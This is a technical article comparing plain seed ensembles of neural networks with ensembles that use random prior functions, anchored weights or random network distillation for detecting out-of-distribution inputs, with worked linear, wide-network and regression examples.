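# Random prior functions and plain deep ensembles compared on out-of-distribution uncertainty

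## Seed ensembles, additive priors and anchored weights

An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained for the same task and used together. Their average prediction is usually more accurate than that of a single network. Where the members disagree on an input, the training data did not settle the answer, so a user can read the spread of their predictions as uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the standard version, the deep ensemble, as a way to measure uncertainty. Its members share one architecture and one training set and differ only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. "Seed ensemble" is a more exact name, since other ensembles of deep networks vary more than the seed.

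Training pushes every member of a seed ensemble towards the right answers on the training data, but nothing pushes the members apart elsewhere. On an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one from a region or source that the training data did not cover, they may disagree or all make the same mistake. Two methods address this by deliberately adding randomness. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each member its own fixed random function. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, pulled each member's weights towards a separate set of random values. Most experiments comparing these methods with prior-free ensembles date from 2018 to 2022. Their results differ on how much the added randomness helps, partly because the experimenter has to choose how large the random part is.

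### Why disagreement should be high on unfamiliar inputs

Osband and colleagues argue that an agent that learns by trial and error and has never received a reward needs some drive that does not come from its data, because its data contain nothing worth pursuing. An ensemble can supply this drive through Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one member at random and takes the action that member rates highest. If all members predict zero reward for places the agent has never visited, every draw leads to the same behaviour and the agent has no reason to explore them.

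The other common use is handing decisions to a person. A hospital could let an ensemble classify photographs of skin lesions and send a doctor the ones on which the members disagree. This works only if the members disagree on kinds of lesion missing from the training set. If they agree on a wrong answer, the doctor never sees the photograph. This failure, in which disagreement is near zero at inputs where the members have no data and may be wrong, is called *collapse*.

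Seed ensembles do sometimes collapse. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks for graph-structured data converge to very similar predictions from independent starting points, even after a shift in the inputs that increases their errors. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a milder case in world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next in an environment. In an ensemble of five seeds, the correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 in situations close to the training data and 0.027 in situations produced by random actions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, gives a general explanation. Disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, so whether it rises on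 unfamiliar inputs has to be checked by experiment.

### Epistemic uncertainty and noise

Disagreement among ensemble members is supposed to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, rather than *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcomes themselves. Osband and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. After many tosses, half of them heads, an observer is nearly certain that the probability of heads is 0.5. Little epistemic uncertainty remains, but the next toss is as unpredictable as before.

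An agent that confuses uncertainty about average payoffs with randomness in outcomes can keep choosing the worse action however much data it collects. Suppose one action pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, another always pays 0.9, and the agent has full information about both. An agent that samples correctly from its beliefs about the average payoffs always takes the sure 0.9, whereas one that samples from the distribution of outcomes draws a 1 for the risky action half the time and takes it, earning 0.4 less on average than the sure action would have paid.

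For a classifier ensemble the usual way to separate the two is an entropy calculation. Write $p_k(x)$ for the class probabilities that member $k$ assigns to input $x$, $\bar p(x)$ for their average over $K$ members, and $H$ for entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even split. The disagreement is then the mutual information

$$\mathrm{MI}(x) = H\big(\bar p(x)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(p_k(x)\big).$$

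The subtracted term, the average entropy of the individual members, represents noise. If two members both give a picture a 50% chance of being a cat, the average is 50%, both terms equal 0.69 (in natural units), and the mutual information is zero. If one member gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but each member has an entropy of only 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. Instead of mutual information, some researchers use the variance of the class probabilities across members, summed over classes, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) did for forecasts of El Niño. For a regression network, which predicts a number, the standard deviation of the members' outputs serves the same purpose.

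Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, objects to the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, because the effect depends on which data is added. In his example, every training input comes from region A, where the labels are fair coin tosses, while a hidden bit fixes the label in region B. A single example from B would reveal that bit, but even a million more from A would not. OOD inputs are often in the same position as those in B, so high disagreement on them is a reason to collect different data, since more of the same may not help at all.

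### Training with seeds, and with resampled data

The recipe for a seed ensemble is short.

1. Choose an architecture, a training set and a loss. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* argued for a proper scoring rule, a loss that rewards honest probabilities; cross-entropy is the common choice for classes.
2. Draw random starting weights for one member.
3. Train that member on the whole training set, shuffled in its own order.
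4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new seeds until there are $K$ members. Ten is typical, and four or five when training is expensive.
5. For a new input, take the average as the prediction and the spread as the disagreement.

*Bootstrapping* changes step 3 by giving each member its own perturbed copy of the data. The classic form draws $n$ examples with replacement from the $n$ available, so some appear several times and roughly 37% not at all. Osband and colleagues flip a coin for each example and each member to decide whether that member trains on it. Another variant gives every example a random positive weight, so no member misses any example. In all of these, the members normally keep their different seeds as well.

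Bootstrapping is limited because it can only resample observed labels. If every reward so far was zero, every resampled data set also contains only zeros, and every ensemble member can fit it by predicting zero everywhere.

Ensemble members that see identical data and differ only in their seeds can still disagree, because a large network can fit the same training set in many ways and its starting weights determine which one training reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, examined this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by measuring the fraction of images on which two networks chose different labels. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed, even when their weights had moved far apart, while networks from different starting points disagreed much more often. Fort and colleagues also varied a single trained network by switching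 off random units or adding random noise to its weights, but the resulting networks' predictions stayed close to the original's. Different starting points gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than any of these methods.

That explains why seed ensembles work on photographs similar to the training set. It doesn't guarantee that they will work on unfamiliar ones, and the graph networks above show that in some architectures, independent initializations do not lead to different functions.

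Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, split a bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty into a part from the seed and a part from resampling the data. On four image and text tasks, the resampling part was only 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. An ordinary seed ensemble recovered 83% to 94% of the seed part and ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96). Jain and Bates measured this on each data set's ordinary test examples, so the result explains why seed ensembles do well near the data but doesn't show how they perform far from it.

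Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, regard seed disagreement as mainly a measure of how sensitive training is to its own randomness. They build ensembles whose members assume different degrees of shift between training and test conditions. I think their view is compatible with seeds accounting for most of the combined variation from seeds and resampling, because both sources can miss the effect of a change in conditions.

 

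### Three ways to add a random prior

An **additive prior** is a second network $p_k$ with random weights that nobody ever trains. Member $k$ predicts the sum of a trainable network and this frozen one, so training looks for the weights $\theta_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i,\; f_{\theta_k}(x_i) + \beta\, p_k(x_i)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the prior scale $\beta$ sets the size of the random part. In the algorithm of Osband and colleagues, each member gets random starting weights, a noisy or bootstrapped copy of the data, and a prior function of its own. Gradient descent then adjusts $\theta_k$ only. The finished member keeps $p_k$ and returns the sum.

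Suppose the label at a training input is 2 and $\beta$ is 2. If one member's prior is 0.5 there, its trainable part must learn to output 1. If another member's prior is −0.3, its trainable part must output 2.6. Both sums equal 2, so the members agree at that input. Far from the data, no label constrains the sums, and they can drift apart. This changes the case of an agent that has only ever seen zeros. Each trainable part learns to cancel its own prior at the visited places, but the cancellation may fail at an unvisited one, which leaves some member with a positive prediction worth following up.

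The ensemble's disagreement away from the data depends on that cancellation failing there. If the trainable part learns $-\beta p_k$ at the data and also matches it elsewhere, the prior vanishes there too and the ensemble collapses. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes how this can happen. Small random networks of the most common type are nearly straight lines over a short interval, and a network that cancels a straight line at a few points also cancels it between them. The shape of the prior function therefore matters as well as $\beta$.

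An **anchored ensemble** has no second network. Each member draws one random set of weights, its anchor, and pays a penalty for moving away from it. For regression, Pearce and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f_{\theta_k}(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_{j}^2}\,\big(\theta_{k,j} - \theta^{\mathrm{anc}}_{k,j}\big)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the weights, $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation from which they draw the anchor for weight $j$. For classification, cross-entropy replaces the squared error and $1/(2\sigma_j^2)$ replaces the ratio. With all anchors at zero the penalty reduces to ordinary weight decay, a routine ingredient of training that pulls every member towards the same point.

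The standard deviation of the anchors serves as the prior scale here. A larger value spreads the anchors more widely and also weakens the pull towards them. The anchors would need a somewhat wider distribution than the prior to reproduce an exact Bayesian answer, even in the simplified Gaussian setting that Pearce and colleagues analyse. Finding that distribution requires a quantity that cannot feasibly be computed for a neural network, so they draw the anchors from the prior itself as an approximation.

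**Prior fitting**, better known as random network distillation, drops the original task altogether. A predictor network $u$ trains to imitate a frozen random network $g$ on the training inputs, and the remaining error is the uncertainty. With $M$ outputs per network,

$$\epsilon^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(u_m(x) - g_m(x)\big)^2.$$

The error should be small on inputs like those $u$ was trained on and larger elsewhere. The formula doesn't use the labels $y$, so the score measures how unfamiliar an input is, regardless of how hard the task is there. One pair of networks with many outputs can stand in for a whole ensemble, so the method needs little compute. Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, proved that a version of this score never falls below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian learner. Zanger, Wu and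 colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, showed that for infinitely wide networks the expected error matches the variance of a seed ensemble.

The additive prior acts on a network's outputs, while the anchor acts on its weights. In a linear model, with suitable noise on the labels, the two give the same distribution of predictions. In a deep network the distributions can differ. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and Fort and colleagues saw weights move a long way during training with little change in the predictions, so the distance between two anchors doesn't directly measure how much the resulting predictions differ. Osband and colleagues found the additive version much better in reinforcement learning and suggested two plausible explanations. The first is that a network has vastly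 more weights than outputs, and it makes sense to state a prior in the smaller space. The second is that starting weights also affect how well gradient descent works, so a method that uses them as the prior needs the same weights to be both a good prior and a good starting point for training.

### What the yardsticks measure

**AUROC** is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across eight small tabular data sets, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* reports a mean AUROC of 0.734 for a bootstrapped ensemble, 0.749 with small random networks as priors, and 0.844 with priors built from random features that vary faster from one input to the next. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an ensemble whose disagreement is 0.0002 on every unfamiliar input and 0.0001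 on every familiar one scores a perfect 1, even though its disagreement has collapsed in absolute terms. The result also depends on the experimenter's choice of unfamiliar data and uncertainty score. Many image studies use the entropy or the top probability of the averaged prediction, and both mix noise with disagreement.

**Log-loss** is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the ensemble gave to the correct answer, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Because it needs a correct answer, it can be computed for blurred or shifted versions of familiar images but not for a photograph of something outside all the classes. It also depends only on the members' average prediction, so two members at 90% and 10% get the same log-loss as two members at 50%. Distinguishing these pairs requires joint predictions, the probabilities of several outcomes together. Young makes a related point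 about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In his two-region example, a predictor that always gives 50% for region B passes every calibration test, even though one observation would settle the answer.

The **share of confident predictions** is the fraction of unfamiliar inputs on which the averaged top probability exceeds some threshold, say 0.9. Because the threshold is absolute, this measure detects the collapsed ensemble that AUROC can miss. But a method can improve on this measure by flattening all its probabilities, so the figure means little without the accuracy and confidence on familiar inputs.

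**Regret** is the reward an agent lost compared with always taking the best action. It tests whether disagreement between ensemble members helps the agent explore, and it can reveal failures that a static test set would miss. It is also the most indirect of the four measures. Regret is low on an easy problem however the members behave far from the data, and high when training is unstable, even if the disagreement is sound. Agents with different ensembles also visit different places, so they end up with different training sets.

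### What "without priors" refers to

In the literature on classification and calibration, ensembles without priors are seed ensembles, as in Fort and colleagues and in Jain and Bates. Fort and colleagues cite earlier findings that bootstrapping can hurt performance. Bootstrapping probably makes individual members less accurate. In Jain and Bates's CIFAR-10 experiments, single members averaged 83% accuracy when trained on the full data and 80% when trained on reweighted data.

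Exploration research usually starts from bootstrapped ensembles. In their main comparison, Osband and colleagues test three of them: one with no prior, one with a penalty that pulls each member towards its own starting weights, and one with an additive prior. Because all three are bootstrapped, the differences between them reflect the prior. A seeds-only ensemble appears only in a small regression example in their appendix. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* also uses a bootstrapped ensemble as its baseline. Pearce and colleagues fall between seeds-only and bootstrapped ensembling. They describe ordinary ensembling as training from different starting points and "sometimes on noisy versions of the training data", but their own anchored loss uses the labels unchanged.

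A result against a bootstrapped ensemble does not carry over to a seed ensemble, or vice versa. Additive priors that beat a bootstrapped ensemble may owe part of their lead to the accuracy that ensemble lost by resampling its data. When an experiment compares a seed ensemble with one whose members have both resampled data and prior functions, it is unclear from the score which of the two made the members' predictions differ.

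## What linear models and very wide networks predict

How much an ensemble's members disagree away from the training data depends on how many of their random differences remain after training. For a linear model with two weights, this can be calculated by hand for each kind of ensemble. Very wide neural networks behave like linear models with many weights, so much of the pattern also holds for them.

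### One weight with data and one without

A linear model with two weights predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ for an input $(x_1,x_2)$. A Bayesian learner starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and updates it with data to get a *posterior*. In this example, the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only observation is a label $y$ at the input (1, 0), with noise of variance 0.1. The observation gives information only about $\theta_1$, because the second coordinate of the input is zero. In the posterior, $\theta_1$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/11}\approx 0.30$, while that of $\theta_2$ is still 1. The predictions of an ensemble that matched the posterior would therefore have a standard deviation of 0.30 at the seen input (1, 0) and 1 at the unseen input (0, 1).

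Suppose that member $k$ minimises

$$5\,(\theta_1-y-z_k)^2+\tfrac12(\theta_1-a_{k1})^2+\tfrac12(\theta_2-a_{k2})^2 .$$

Here $z_k$ is random noise that the experimenter adds to the label, and $a_{k1}$ and $a_{k2}$ are random draws from the prior. The factor 5 is half the data weight of 10, which is one over the noise variance, and the penalty has weight 1, one over the prior variance. The minimum is at

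$$\theta_1=\frac{10\,(y+z_k)+a_{k1}}{11},\qquad \theta_2=a_{k2}.$$

*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) analyses linear ensembles with a loss of this form and switches its random parts on and off. Doing the same here gives the following disagreements between ensemble members.

| What differs between members | At the seen input (1, 0) | At the unseen input (0, 1) |
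|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the seed, with the penalty centred on zero | 0 | 0 |
| Label noise | 0.29 | 0 |
| Prior draws | 0.09 | 1 |
| Label noise and prior draws | 0.30 | 1 |
| Starting weights only, no penalty | 0 | standard deviation of the starting weights |

With a penalty, the loss has exactly one minimum, so members that share the loss end at the same weights whatever their seeds (Dwaracherla and colleagues, Proposition 2). Label noise, which stands in for bootstrapping here, moves only $\theta_1$, so it has no effect at the unseen input. Prior draws contribute only $a_{k1}/11$ to $\theta_1$, which gives the 0.09, but $\theta_2$ equals $a_{k2}$ in full. With both kinds of randomness, the variance of $\theta_1$ is $(100\times0.1+1)/121=1/11$, the exact posterior value. Their Proposition 1 extends this match to any linear problem with normal prior and noise, as long as the label noise,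 the draws and the weights in the loss have the right sizes.

More data at (1, 0) widen the gap there. After ten observations, disagreement at the seen input is about 0.01 with prior draws alone, compared with 0.10 for the posterior. Both stay at 1 at the unseen input. So the model predicts that bootstrapping matters mostly where there are data, and priors where there are none.

The draws can enter as anchors, as in the loss above, or as an additive prior. Osband and colleagues show in Lemma 3 that both give the same result in a linear model. For example, with $y=2$, no label noise, and a member whose draws are 0.5 and −1.2, anchoring gives $\theta_1=20.5/11\approx1.86$ and $\theta_2=-1.2$. With an additive prior, the frozen part contributes 0.5 and −1.2, and the trainable part, penalized towards zero, ends at $10\times1.5/11\approx1.36$ and 0. The sums are again 1.86 and −1.2.

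If the draws have standard deviation $\beta$ instead of 1, the disagreement at (0, 1) is exactly $\beta$. An ensemble with $\beta=0.01$ has almost collapsed there and one with $\beta=100$ is extremely uncertain, yet both make the same average prediction at (1, 0). No amount of training or validation data from (1, 0) can correct a bad choice of $\beta$, because such data contain no information about $\theta_2$. They could guide the choice only if the experimenter also assumed that both weights have the same prior scale.

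### One scale for seen and unseen inputs

An anchored ensemble with unchanged labels has prior draws but no label noise, and Pearce and colleagues proved that, for normal distributions, it in general underestimates the posterior variance. In the example, the ensemble's variance for $\theta_1$ is 1/121, while the posterior variance is 1/11. To correct this, their formula widens the anchor distribution to a variance of 11 for $\theta_1$ and leaves it at 1 for $\theta_2$, because the data constrain only $\theta_1$.

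Ordinary prior draws are already correct for weights that have no effect on the fit to the training data. Pearce and colleagues call these weights *extrapolation parameters* and show that they keep their full prior variance. For example, if a network classifies handwritten digits and the corner pixels are blank in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to those pixels never receive any input. When a test image has ink in a corner, those weights affect the output, and the ensemble members differ by as much as their anchors do. A hidden unit that outputs zero on all the training data has the same effect, because the data don't constrain the weight that follows it. Anchoring is also exact when the data determine one combination of weights precisely, such as the sum of two weights, and don't constrain the other combinations.

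The shortfall near the data doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In the example, disagreement at the unseen input is 11 times the disagreement at the seen input under anchoring, compared with 3.3 times in the posterior. AUROC doesn't fall when an ensemble underestimates its uncertainty on familiar inputs.

A score that does penalise this can push the prior scale in the wrong direction. Dwaracherla and colleagues measure the distance between the ensemble's distribution of weights and the posterior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on this distance for ensembles that have the right average but no bootstrapping. The bound is zero if the data are equally informative, relative to the noise, in every direction, and it rises as the directions become more unequal.

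In the two-weight example the floor is 0.59. With $\beta=1$, the correct prior scale, the divergence is 3.80, almost entirely because the members agree too closely at the seen input. The best choice is $\beta=\sqrt6\approx2.45$, which reaches the floor. It raises the disagreement at the seen input to 0.22, still short of 0.30, and at the unseen input to 2.45, well over twice the correct value. Someone who tunes $\beta$ on this kind of score without bootstrapping will therefore pick a prior that is too large for unseen inputs, because it compensates for the missing noise at seen ones. With label noise, $\beta=1$ is correct at both inputs.

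### The prior that seeds supply

Dwaracherla and colleagues object that seed ensembles fail a basic check because they produce no variety in linear regression. That is true only when the loss has a single minimum. Without the penalty, the loss in the example is $5(\theta_1-y)^2$, which doesn't depend on $\theta_2$, so every value of $\theta_2$ is equally good and gradient descent never changes it. If the members' initial values of $\theta_2$ have a standard deviation of 0.5, their disagreement at the unseen input is 0.5 after training.

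At that input, this seed ensemble is indistinguishable from one with prior draws and $\beta=0.5$. The seeds therefore act as an implicit prior. Its size depends on the scale of the starting weights, which engineers set so that gradient descent runs well, not to express uncertainty.

Weight decay gradually erases the implicit prior. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.0005, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies $\theta_2$ by 0.99995. After 20,000 steps, 37% of the initial disagreement at (0, 1) is left, and after 100,000 steps, less than 1%. Proposition 2 describes the end point of this process, which a real training run may not reach. Additive and anchored priors don't fade this way. Random priors should therefore improve most on plain ensembles when training is long and weight decay is strong, or when the initial weights are small.

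### Very wide networks

When a network's layers are very wide, training barely moves any single weight, and the output changes almost linearly with the weights. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this to describe a seed ensemble trained for a long time on squared error. In the limit of infinite width, a trained member predicts

$$f_\infty(x)=w(x)\cdot Y+\big[f_0(x)-w(x)\cdot f_0(X)\big],$$

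where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, and $f_0$ is the function that the member computed before training, with its random starting weights. The vector $w(x)$ describes how far a correction at each training input carries over to $x$. The first term is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from the bracket. If $x$ has nothing in common with the training inputs, $w(x)$ is zero and each member returns its initial function unchanged, just as $\theta_2$ kept its starting value.

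Collapse occurs when the bracket is zero, which happens when the initial function's value at $x$ can be computed exactly from its values at the training inputs using $w(x)$. Initial functions that are nearly straight lines come close to this. The labels don't appear in the bracket, so in this limit a seed ensemble's disagreement doesn't depend on them, and the same is true of prior fitting.

This disagreement is not the spread of a Bayesian posterior. In a Bayesian model of this type, a single kernel determines both how much predictions vary before any data arrive and how strongly an observation at one input affects the prediction at another. In a wide network, these depend on two different kernels. The first, $K$, is the covariance of the initial function. The second, the *neural tangent kernel* $\Theta$, governs learning and so determines $w(x)$. The last layer's contribution to $\Theta$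 equals $K$, but the earlier layers add terms that affect learning and have no counterpart in the initial variation. Unless $K$ and $\Theta$ are proportional, the seed ensemble is not the posterior of any prior.

He and colleagues add the missing variety by giving each member an extra random function, with covariance $\Theta-K$, that training never changes. They build it by multiplying the gradient of the member's output at its starting weights by a second random draw of weights whose last layer is set to zero. The architecture therefore determines the shape and size of this additive prior. He and colleagues also prove that in the wide limit the corrected ensemble has the same average prediction as the seed ensemble and at least as much disagreement at every input.

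Suppose there is one training input, and the initial outputs have variance 1 at both that input and a test input, with covariance 0.5. Suppose also that $\Theta$ is 2 at each input and 0.8 between them. Then $w=0.4$, and the seed ensemble's variance at the test input is $1-2(0.4)(0.5)+0.4^2=0.76$. The corrected ensemble's variance is $2-0.8^2/2=1.68$, so the standard deviation across members rises from 0.87 to 1.30.

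Whether the increase is useful depends on whether the seed ensemble was overconfident. He and colleagues say that no general answer is possible, but they expect an advantage when the data shift between training and use, and they found gains in several OOD tests. They also had to choose a scale in classification, where they tuned a factor to match the size of the added function to that of the class labels.

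The same formulas give two predictions less favourable to random priors. He and colleagues also derive the disagreement of an ensemble with randomised priors at the scale of the network's initial weights. As the label noise goes to zero, their expression becomes the one for a seed ensemble, so a prior at that scale would add nothing to what the seeds already provide.

The other prediction is that adding a scaled prior to ordinary random starts will not improve an AUROC computed from the disagreement, apart from chance variation in a small ensemble, if the frozen network has the same architecture and initial distribution as the trainable one. In that case, the initial covariance grows from $K$ to $(1+\beta^2)K$, so the disagreement grows by the factor $\sqrt{1+\beta^2}$ at every input, or about 3.2 for $\beta=3$, and the order of the inputs stays the same. To improve the AUROC, the frozen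 function needs a different shape from the initial function, or the networks have to leave the wide, penalty-free regime. The tabular results in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* fit this loosely, since small random networks barely raised the AUROC and faster-varying functions raised it much more, although the baseline there was a bootstrapped ensemble of ordinary size.

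Practical networks may well leave the linear regime. The linear description holds only near a network's starting weights, so He et al. anchor each ensemble member at its own starting weights. Pearce et al., however, got better results when they drew the anchors and the starting weights separately.

### Prior fitting in the same picture

A predictor trained to imitate a frozen random network $g$ minimises the error of $u(x)-g(x)$ against a target of zero, so it is an additive-prior member with $\beta=1$ and every label set to zero. This explains the match with seed ensembles that Zanger and colleagues proved, because the disagreement of infinitely wide networks doesn't depend on the labels.

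The squared error between the predictor and the target is on average twice the ensemble variance, because both networks' random initializations add to it. Half the squared error, averaged over $M$ outputs, has the same distribution as the variance across $M+1$ separately trained networks.

This distribution also describes how noisy the disagreement of a small ensemble is. The measured variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are members. With five members, its standard deviation is 71% of the true variance. The measured variance falls below a tenth of the true variance about 25% of the time with two members and about 2% of the time with five. So a two-member ensemble can appear to have collapsed at an input where the true variance is still substantial.

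Zanger and colleagues then replace the target with the same gradient-based function that He and colleagues add to their ensembles. With this target, the predictor's error has the spread of the Bayesian posterior with kernel $\Theta$. Adding the error of one randomly chosen output to an average prediction gives one draw from that posterior, which Thompson sampling requires.

To check the theory, Zanger and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 10 points in three dimensions and compared the variance of 512 separate models with the errors of a 512-output predictor on 5,000 test points. The discrepancy fell steeply as the layers became wider, but this is an easy test. The proofs also assume full-batch training on a fixed data set with features that never change, and an exploring agent violates the fixed-data assumption because it keeps collecting data. As Zanger and colleagues point out, the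 independence of the $M$ outputs also depends on the infinite-width limit. In a network that learns features, outputs that share hidden layers need not be independent.

### Networks of ordinary width

At finite width, the seed affects each member's tangent kernel as well as its initial function, so members extrapolate differently from the same labels even if they all start from the zero function. In *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022) split the variance into a part from the initial functions, a part from the differences between kernels, and a part from the interaction of the two. The second and third parts shrink in proportion to one over the width, so only the first remains in the infinite limit.

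In 300 networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained on a star-shaped pattern of points in a plane, the part from the initial functions grew with distance from the data and reached about 0.1. The kernel part stayed below 0.03 and depended on the angle between the input and the data points. The interplay was negligible. The kernel part is proportional to the square of the labels' overall size, so it is exactly zero for an agent that has only ever received zero rewards. All the disagreement then has to come from the initial functions or from an added prior.

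Kobayashi and colleagues also trained networks in the normal way but removed one source of variation between members at a time. In one variant, all members start from the same weights and differ only by a fixed random network added to each one's output. This is an additive-prior ensemble with a shared initialization and priors at the scale of the initial function. In another variant, they subtract each member's initial function, which leaves only the kernel differences.

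On the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, with five fully connected networks, the shared-start ensemble detected images from three other data sets better than the seed ensemble, with AUROCs of 0.988, 0.943 and 0.995 against 0.974, 0.930 and 0.991. Subtracting the initial function lowered all three scores. On CIFAR-10, with five small convolutional networks, the shared-start ensemble was worse on every comparison. On photographs of house numbers it scored 0.455, which is worse than guessing, while the seed ensemble scored 0.557.

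They repeated the test with ensembles of eight much larger residual networks on CIFAR-10, well outside the conditions of the theory. With cross-entropy loss, the seed ensemble and both variants were within 0.008 of one another on all five unfamiliar data sets. With squared error, the shared-start ensemble did worse than the seed ensemble by 0.022 to 0.052. The added function had no separate scale to tune in any of these runs.

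## Regression experiments with unseen regions

With a single input variable, one plot can show the training points, an ensemble's average prediction, and how much its members disagree near the data and in the gaps. Three research groups drew such plots between 2018 and 2020, and the seed ensemble collapsed in one of the three cases. A September 2026 study then found collapse in the gaps between clusters of training points, both in seed ensembles and in ensembles with the usual additive prior.

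### Eleven points and a small network

Osband and colleagues (2018) train on eleven inputs spaced evenly from −1 to 1. The target is 5 at $x=1$ and 0 at the other ten inputs. The networks have two hidden layers of 20 rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged, so a network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces, which bends only where a unit switches on or off.

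The seed ensemble fitted all eleven points exactly, and its members barely disagreed anywhere, even far to the left and right of the data. The bootstrapped ensemble's members disagreed widely to the right and hardly at all to the left. Osband and colleagues write that adding a prior easily remedies this, whether the prior is additive or anchored at each member's starting weights.

Bootstrapping gives a lopsided result because of how it resamples. If a member's training set is eleven points drawn with replacement from the eleven available, it omits the point at $x=1$ with probability $(10/11)^{11}\approx0.35$. A member trained without that point has only zero labels, so it predicts roughly 0 at $x=2$. A member trained with it rises from 0 at $x=0.8$ to 5 at $x=1$, and predicts about 30 at $x=2$ if that line continues. On the left, the labels are all zero, so the members' predictions agree.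 The wide band on the right therefore depends on a single label. The predictions would also vary at $x=1$, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, although the label there is known.

The evidence is a plot of one small data set, without a score. It shows that a seed ensemble can collapse on both sides of its data, but it can't show how wide the band of an ensemble with priors should be, because that requires a correct answer to compare with.

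### A Gaussian process as the correct answer

Pearce and colleagues (2020) used Gaussian processes to find what a Bayesian ensemble of neural networks should predict. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a computer can calculate its posterior exactly for small data sets. A network with one hidden layer and random weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer gets wider, so the posterior of the matching process can serve as the reference for an ensemble of such networks.

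Their first comparison uses six points on the curve $y=x\sin(5x)$, with the widest gap between $x=-0.8$ and $x=-0.1$. They trained ten anchored networks of 100 hidden units and compared them with the Gaussian process and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from a posterior. The anchored ensemble matched both closely, in the gaps and outside the data. Two faster approximations did poorly between the points. One was variational inference that treats the weights as independent, and the other was dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. Osband and colleagues found that dropout's spread also fails to shrink as more data arrive.

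A second comparison changes only the loss, so it is more directly relevant to random priors. Pearce and colleagues took 20 points between −1.5 and 1.5 from a noisy sine curve and shifted the last one down to make it a slight outlier. They then trained ten networks of 1,000 hidden units each in three ways.

- With no penalty, which makes a seed ensemble, the members varied but overfitted the data.
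- With a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, the members ended up close to a single solution and lost most of their variety.
- With a penalty towards separate anchors, the result resembled the Gaussian process.

The anchors make the ensemble members disagree outside the data because some hidden units are inactive within it. In this test the anchors for the hidden weights $w$ and biases $b$ have the same variance, 10. Each unit switches on or off at $x=-b/w$, which falls outside the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 for about 37% of units. Half of those, or roughly 190 of the 1,000 hidden units, are inactive throughout the interval and become active only beyond it. Their outgoing weights are extrapolation parameters, so the members' predictions diverge once the units switch on.

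Disagreement in a gap between data points needs a different mechanism, and an appendix by Pearce and colleagues gives a small example. There are two training points, at $x=-5$ and $x=5$, both with target 0. The network has two hidden units with fixed input weights, which output $\max(-0.8x-1,\,0)$ and $\max(-0.4x+0.1,\,0)$. At $x=5$ both output 0. At $x=-5$ they output 3 and 2.1, so to fit the data, the two output weights only have to satisfy $3v_1+2.1v_2\approx0$.

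One member may settle on the weights $(0.7,-1)$ and another on $(-0.7,1)$, and both fit the data perfectly. At $x=-1.25$ the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs 0.6, so one member predicts −0.6 and the other +0.6. With the prior variance of 0.5 and noise variance of 0.01 that Pearce and colleagues use, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.10 at the data point $x=-5$ and 0.35 in the gap at $x=-1.25$. An anchored ensemble also gives 0.35 in the gap but only 0.004 at the data point, an underestimate near data that is expected from the linear example. If a penalty pulled every member towards zero instead, they would all end at $(0,0)$ and agree everywhere.

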